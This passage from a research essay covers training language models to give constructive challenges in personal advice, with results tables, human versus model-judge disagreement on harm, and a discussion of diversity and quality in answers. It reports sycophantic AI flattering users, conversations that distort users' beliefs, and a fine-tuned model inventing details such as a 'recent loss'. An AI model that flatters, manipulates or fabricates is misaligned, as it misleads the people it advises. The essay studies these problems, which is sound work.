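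The table shows how often the main versions challenged people constructively, averaged across the judges Gemma and Qwen. The last two columns give changes from the ordinary model on seven-point scales.

| Training | Challenge when needed | Challenge when not needed | Honesty | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 13.5% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Copying human replies | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 | +1.44 |
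| Approach only (SFT) | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Quality only | 28.6% | 2.8% | +0.64 | −0.32 |
| Approach (SFT), then quality | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 | −0.36 |

The model trained with the combined recipe challenged people who needed it almost as often as the imitation model did, and people who didn't need it about half as often. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model already writes. The ordinary model rarely produced a constructive challenge even in six attempts, so a quality score had few to reward. Teaching the approach first made such challenges more common, and the quality stage could then favour the good ones.

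One test post came from a driver who had deliberately pulled out in front of a speeding car. When quality training started from the ordinary model, the reply after 150 steps was about a fine line between assertiveness and confrontation. When the model was taught the approach first, the reply after 150 steps of quality training was that he had endangered both drivers. These are single replies, so they only illustrate the difference.

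Nobody tested teaching quality first and approach second. Teaching the approach by DPO before the quality stage helped less, raising needed challenges to 33.0%, but rounding erased part of the DPO training when the researchers merged it into the model. The evidence is therefore stronger for doing both than for any particular order.

The combined recipe also matched the constructive version of the human approach more often, in 40.7% of situations compared with 23.6% for the ordinary model. This alone doesn't show good judgment about what each person needs, because Healer was the most common target and a model that wrote only Healers would have scored 47% or 49%, depending on the judge. A fairer score gives Healer, Stoic and Technician situations equal weight, so that always writing Healers earns 33.3%. On that score, with Gemma as the judge, the ordinary model got 30.8% and the combined recipe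 44.9%. The combined recipe did improve the model's choices, but the model still often chose the wrong approach.

The model may already have the information it needs to choose a suitable approach. A simple classifier using the ordinary model's internal state before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a Stoic, while the model wrote a Stoic reply in only 5% of them. But across the three types, a classifier using only the model's input representations of the words did nearly as well, so the clues may be in the wording of the posts, and the model may not use them when choosing an approach.

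### More help expected, and more harm

A second group of 159 raters compared the ordinary model with three of the retrained ones. They ranked the model trained with the combined recipe above the ordinary model 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. They also rated its potential harm 0.21 points higher than the ordinary model's, whereas the model judges had rated it 0.36 points lower. Both the longer-term advantage and the increase in harm remained statistically significant, though narrowly, after correction for the number of comparisons.

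The disagreement about harm is a reason to distrust the model judges' other scores. Gemma supplied the training reward as well as half of the evaluation, and Qwen was only a partial check on it. When Gemma picked the best of 64 replies from the ordinary model, the improvement in quality was 56% as large by Qwen's scores as by Gemma's. Comparing the two judges also can't reveal errors that both make.

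The raters may have noticed real errors, since the version that learned only the approach sometimes invented details. For example, it mentioned a "recent loss" to someone whose son had taken an overdose, though nobody had died. The raters may also have considered blunt advice riskier in general. The study can't separate these explanations.

No one observed whether the advice helped, either. The raters were predicting what would happen to strangers, and for the question about longer-term help they were told to value responsibility and realistic next steps even if a reply was less comforting. That wording favours replies that challenge the person, though not every kind of challenge, because the first group had answered the same question and still rejected the imitation models.

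### Comfort now and help later

Preference tuning usually relies on judgments from people who have just read a reply, so it may reward comfort over later benefit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering advice about their conflicts higher in quality than advice that didn't flatter them, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use the model that gave it again. Yet the flattering advice made them less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

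Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which an AI model might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell well below average where users seemed to have acted on the model's value judgments or suggested actions, and many of them expressed regret. But approval stayed above average where users had apparently accepted a false picture of reality, since people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed.

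A pleasant conversation may not bring lasting benefits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that tried to build a relationship raised people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The effect shrank over repeated sessions, and people's longer-term psychological and social health didn't improve.

The British trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* comes closer to measuring the consequences of advice. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than a control group that had talked about hobbies, but the difference didn't last. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved participants' well-being two to three weeks later, though not beyond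 the control group's. This is modest evidence for fitting advice to the person.

Three weeks is too short to judge a career choice, and general well-being is an imprecise measure of how any single decision turned out. Longer contact with a model doesn't help if researchers don't measure the results of its advice. In the five-day trial in *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day. The trial measured how close they felt to the AI and how much they told it, but not whether their relationships improved.

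### When rare options are rare because they are bad

All five example replies to the student recommend the resits. Kumar and colleagues measured variety of approach, so we can't tell from their results whether a wider range of options would help. Their imitation models do show what can happen when training adds uncommon replies without a check on their quality.

The same danger applies to options, and it is the best argument against making variety a goal. Most things that nobody recommends are bad ideas. Suppose that 80 of every 100 common suggestions would be valid for a particular user, but only 5 of every 100 rare ones, and that a quality check passes 90% of the valid suggestions and 10% of the invalid ones. Then 97% of the common suggestions that pass would be valid, but only 32% of the rare ones. A second check of the same accuracy would raise the 32% to 81% if its errors were independent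 of the first's, but they wouldn't be if both checks were AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

Bad suggestions also have consequences. In the British trial, people followed more than 60% of the advice that an AI judge rated as high-stakes, and they were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. The link with surprise is only a correlation, but it suggests that users won't reliably reject strange advice.

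*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) both report that post-training usually makes answers better as well as more alike. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only the different answers that pass a quality test, so that bad answers are not rewarded for being different.

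The researchers gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each. A program counted as working if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as different if their results differed. Base models looked the most varied when the researchers compared embeddings, but few of their programs worked. Preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, because many more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, though, theirs were more repetitive than those from the supervised models.

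Advice could follow the same pattern. Imagine that 20 of a base model's 100 replies are sound and recommend ten different options between them, while 90 of a tuned model's replies are sound and recommend 15. The tuned model offers more good options, and most of the variety it lost was worthless. But the apprenticeship might be among the base model's ten and missing from the tuned model's 15. Shypula and colleagues' measure would still count the change as an improvement, because it gives every distinct answer equal credit, regardless of who needs it.

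Advice also has no test as clear as whether a program runs. A judge who scores general quality may mark down a sound option because it is unfamiliar, just as the raters may have mistaken bluntness for harm. It would be better to identify which facts make the option suitable and check whether this user has mentioned them.
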